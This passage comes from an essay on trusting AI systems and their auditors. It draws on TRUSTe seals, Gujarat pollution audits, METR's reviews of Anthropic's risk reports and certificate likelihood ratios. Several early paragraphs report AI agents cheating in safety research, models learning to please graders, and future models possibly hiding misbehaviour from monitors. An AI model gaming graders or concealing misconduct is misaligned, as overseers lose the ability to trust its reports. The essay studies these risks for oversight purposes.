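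Clymer's conditions are also harder to establish than they sound. An agent that had learned in training to please graders would look competent and safe to its examiners, so meeting the second condition is little evidence that the first is met. Højmark and colleagues showed that this kind of training can make honesty depend more on what the graders seem to want. AISI says cheating would be especially dangerous in safety research because success there is so hard to verify.

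Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review about 1,600 transcripts of their work. It found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4 percent). Anthropic thinks the review caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. If they don't, a lower count could mean that they cheat less or that they hide it better.

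Some experiments could change minds on either side. Researchers could collect hard safety questions whose answers they know, keep the answers from everyone who trains or grades an agent, and check whether the agent's reports on those questions are true. Clymer's position would be much stronger if agents trained on easy questions stayed honest on these hard ones, even as the gap in difficulty grew. It would be stronger still if finished models' honesty stopped depending on what they believed graders rewarded, or if auditors could reliably find dishonesty that other researchers had secretly trained into a model. It would be weaker if agents passed every visible check but failed on the questions with hidden answers, particularly if their errors tended to be what reviewers wanted to hear.

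None of this would fully answer Yudkowsky, because the real handover would involve questions whose answers nobody knows. To persuade him, researchers would probably also need to explain why their training produces honest reports even when graders can't recognize the truth. Confession training at least offers a short explanation of this kind, that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. Researchers could test it by giving a model a strong reason to lie in its confession, on a question where an admission is no easier for the grader to confirm than a denial. If the model still confessed, that would be some evidence that its honesty didn't depend on the grader.

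## Whether audits and certificates pick out trustworthy sources

A pharmacist can't give an AI model a strong reason to lie and see whether it confesses. An auditor could run tests like that for her, but she would have to trust the auditor's report, just as she now trusts what the AI system says about drugs. If she looked for a body that accredits auditors, she would need a reason to trust that body too.

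The sociologist Susan Shapiro described this pattern in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). Investors, patients and others who depend on strangers they cannot watch rely on auditors, licensing boards, regulators, insurers and other "guardians of trust", as Shapiro called them. But the guardians are strangers too, and each has new opportunities to cheat. When one fails, society usually appoints another to watch it. Shapiro thought that the more a society tries to control trust, the more it may come to depend on it.

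In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a longer chain of guarantees is no better than a short one unless it ends in a source that people trust. She also thought that heavy accountability could damage the trustworthiness it was supposed to secure. Officials tend to choose targets that are easy to measure, and professionals then work towards them. Keeping records for inspectors also takes time that doctors could spend with patients. AI developers can work towards targets too. If a certificate depended on a fixed set of drug questions, a developer could train its system on similar questions without improving it much at anything else.

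The regress is less of a problem if each layer has to check only a small part of the layer below. Suppose an auditor marks 1,000 of an AI system's answers about drugs, and a second body re-marks 50 of them, chosen at random, and publishes the results. If the auditor had marked 100 wrong answers as right, the chance that the sample would miss them all is about half of 1 percent. Anyone with a drug reference could then look up five of the 50, so the chain does not need another auditor.

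An auditor must also face a penalty for a false report and, as with an AI agent's bond, the penalty has to be large if discovery is unlikely. If an auditor could keep a $50,000 client by passing a bad system, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, passing the system is unprofitable on average only if discovery would cost the auditor more than $500,000. Losing its accreditation, and with it every other client, might cost that much. The regress is therefore harmless in principle, but real certifiers may face few rechecks and small penalties.

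### Seals on websites

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private organization that certified how they handled personal information. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it, in a sample of about half a million popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. Its software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from each site on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal with stricter entry requirements.

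| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less if it had the TRUSTe seal. One certified company made advertising software that could install itself without consent and come back after people removed it. Signing up at another certified site led to 485 emails a week.

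Economists call this adverse selection. A seal is worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, so bad sites have more reason to apply. A strict certifier would reject them, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified, so rejecting an applicant meant forgoing a fee.

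TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. The sites that passed could still have been worse than average if bad sites were much more likely to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict, but visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was generally safe. The result also held when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, so certified sites did not do worse merely because they had more features that could fail a test.

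Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's respectable early members gave its seal a good reputation, which later applicants could pay to exploit because visitors were slow to learn that the seal was worthless. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend reflects which sites joined and left, not whether individual sites got worse.

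BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members appeared more trustworthy than average, but with only three bad sites among them, the difference was not statistically significant. The extra checks caused a backlog, and the programme later closed to new applicants. Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope certificates will let buyers reward better AI systems, but buyers did not clearly reward BBBOnLine for its stricter checks.

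### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found in the Indian state of Gujarat that a certifier can do much better when its incentives change. Plants there had to submit pollution audits from private auditors whom they chose and paid. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot from chimneys), when 59 percent actually did. False readings tended to fall just below the limit.

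The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. According to 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them entered a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency went back to a random sample of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and took the same readings again.
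4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives, rather than the auditors' character, must have made the difference.

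The trial tested all four changes together, so Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed. Still, it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified sites, because the plants did not choose which system to join. It also suggests a limit to O'Neill's worry about accountability. Closer monitoring made these auditors more honest, probably because the agency measured the pollution itself rather than a convenient substitute. The final check on the auditors' reports was a reading that any competent laboratory could repeat.

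Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund that hired the auditors. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own, as the plants in Gujarat used to. Random assignment requires a good supply of qualified auditors. A country could probably train enough people to test drug-interaction checkers, but few organizations can assess the most advanced models.

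Back-checks would work for some claims about AI and not others. A second team could put a random sample of the auditor's drug questions to the same version of the system and compare the results. But if an auditor concluded that a model was very unlikely to have hidden aims, the second team would have no single measurement to repeat and could offer only another opinion. Both teams could also be wrong for the same reason if the model recognized their tests.

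Gujarat also had numerical limits and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding them. AI developers have no comparable limits for the risk of losing control of their systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled ways to measure this risk and that companies' claims about it are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works with the evaluator METR, thinks outsiders should focus on producing evidence before they try to certify anything.

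### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has come closest to auditing a leading AI company's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned models and concluded that the risk was low as of July. It argued, among other things, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. The report also included a review by Claude, which is not an independent auditor because it is Anthropic's own model.

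Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR gained later. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions.

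The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. These judgments are consistent, because limited capabilities are a reason to think the risk is low even if the report's methods would have missed a higher one. That reason weakens each time a company trains a more capable model, so the reassurance may not last.

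The internal version included examples, withheld from the public one, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of a monitor's failures could help someone evade it. But a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can add something even without testing a model, if the company shows the reviewer more than it publishes.

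### Access, independence and pay

METR's access has varied. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, received written answers to questions and interviewed people at Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

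Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

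Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. Evaluators used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release, but some of the worst harms could occur earlier, while only the developer is using the model. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. A tester who sees only the final model has to rely on what the company says about its earlier use of the model and its procedures, much as TRUSTe relied on what its applicants said.

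METR published its first findings under the new terms in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

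| METR's work on Anthropic | What it could see | What it had to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Most of the evidence it found most informative |

METR's greater access may well have led it to better conclusions, but readers were less able to judge them. Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists could evaluate the evaluators. Scientists would then have to trust METR's honesty, but not its judgment on hard questions. In November, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its judgment mattered a good deal. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence confidentially and publish its own conclusion. Readers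 would learn more from this if neither team knew the other's conclusion beforehand.

An auditor that relies on a company for access also risks losing it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these connections would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

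These are serious objections, and the promise a month later not to veto METR's conclusions answers only part of them. METR's record is some evidence against them. In May, METR (2026) said an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. In October, its reviewers sharply criticized the next report. A captured auditor would probably have been gentler, although nobody knows what a less friendly auditor would have found with the same access.

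Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit, but Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI products and might not meet a strict reading of those criteria. A central fund like Gujarat's would reduce conflicts of interest from fees, but not from friendships or the hope of other business. It also would not stop a company from withdrawing an auditor's access. Preventing that would probably take a law or a contract that is costly to break.

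### When a certificate carries information

For a certificate to raise a buyer's confidence, good systems must be more likely than bad ones to have it, as Edelman shows from Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = share of good systems with the certificate / share of bad systems with the certificate.

When a pharmacist sees the certificate, she should multiply the odds that the system is good by this ratio, as she would after a second system's agreement, so a ratio below 1 lowers them. The older institutions did poorly by this measure:

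| Signal | Good sources with it | Bad sources with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 0.17% | 0.38% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine seal | 0.055% | 0.023% | 2.4 |
| Passing a dust audit in Gujarat, old system | At most 100% | At least 88% | At most 1.1 |

Of every 100 plants in Gujarat, 59 exceeded the dust limit but auditors reported only 7, so at least 52 violators must have passed. If the new system cut false passes for dust by 80 percent, as it did for false reports overall, and every clean plant still passed, the ratio of the clean plants' pass rate to the violators' would rise to almost 6.

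Suppose there are 100 drug-interaction systems, 60 good and 40 bad. Half the good ones apply for a certificate, and so do three quarters of the bad ones, because they need it more. That makes 30 applicants of each kind. A strict test passes 90 percent of the good applicants and 30 percent of the bad ones, so 27 good systems and nine bad ones get the certificate. The likelihood ratio is (27/60) / (9/40), or 2. The odds that a certified system is good are therefore 3:1, up from 3:2 before certification, which raises the probability from 60 to 75 percent.

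If the test were lax and passed 70 percent of bad applicants, the certificate would count slightly against a system. If the test were strict and every system had to take it, the certificate would be worth more:

| Scheme | Good systems certified | Bad systems certified | Likelihood ratio | Chance a certified system is good | Chance an uncertified system is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, strict | 27 | 9 | 2 | 75% | 52% |
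| Voluntary, lax | 27 | 21 | 0.86 | 56% | 63% |
| Compulsory, strict | 54 | 12 | 3 | 82% | 18% |

The ratio is the product of two others: the rate at which good systems apply relative to bad ones (here 50 to 75), and the rate at which they pass (90 to 30). Adverse selection lowers the first, and a compulsory scheme avoids this because every system must apply. Large buyers could have much the same effect by insisting on certificates, as they did with SOC 2 audits of data protection. The lack of a certificate would then be informative too. Buyers can infer less from it under a voluntary scheme, because many good systems never apply.

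A scheme can improve the second ratio by making it harder for bad systems to pass. For example, it could use fresh questions, recheck a random sample of each auditor's work, and pay auditors from a fund that the developers do not control. "Good" must also mean good at the buyer's task, because a certificate could have an excellent ratio for common drug pairs and a ratio of 1 for rare ones. The certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model, unless somebody repeats the tests.

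The share of bad systems that pass an audit is the hardest number to find, because the auditor does not know which systems it has wrongly passed. Jurkovic and colleagues had a similar doubt about Anthropic's methods. If Anthropic would have reported a low risk whether or not its models were dangerous, its report should hardly change anyone's mind. METR based its agreement mostly on other evidence, about the models' capabilities.

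Researchers could estimate this number by giving auditors systems with deliberate faults, without telling them which ones were faulty. They would need quite a few faulty systems, because even if an auditor rejected all ten it was given, its true pass rate for such systems could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. If it also passed 90 percent of good systems, the likelihood ratio could be as low as 3.5, before accounting for any difference in who applies.
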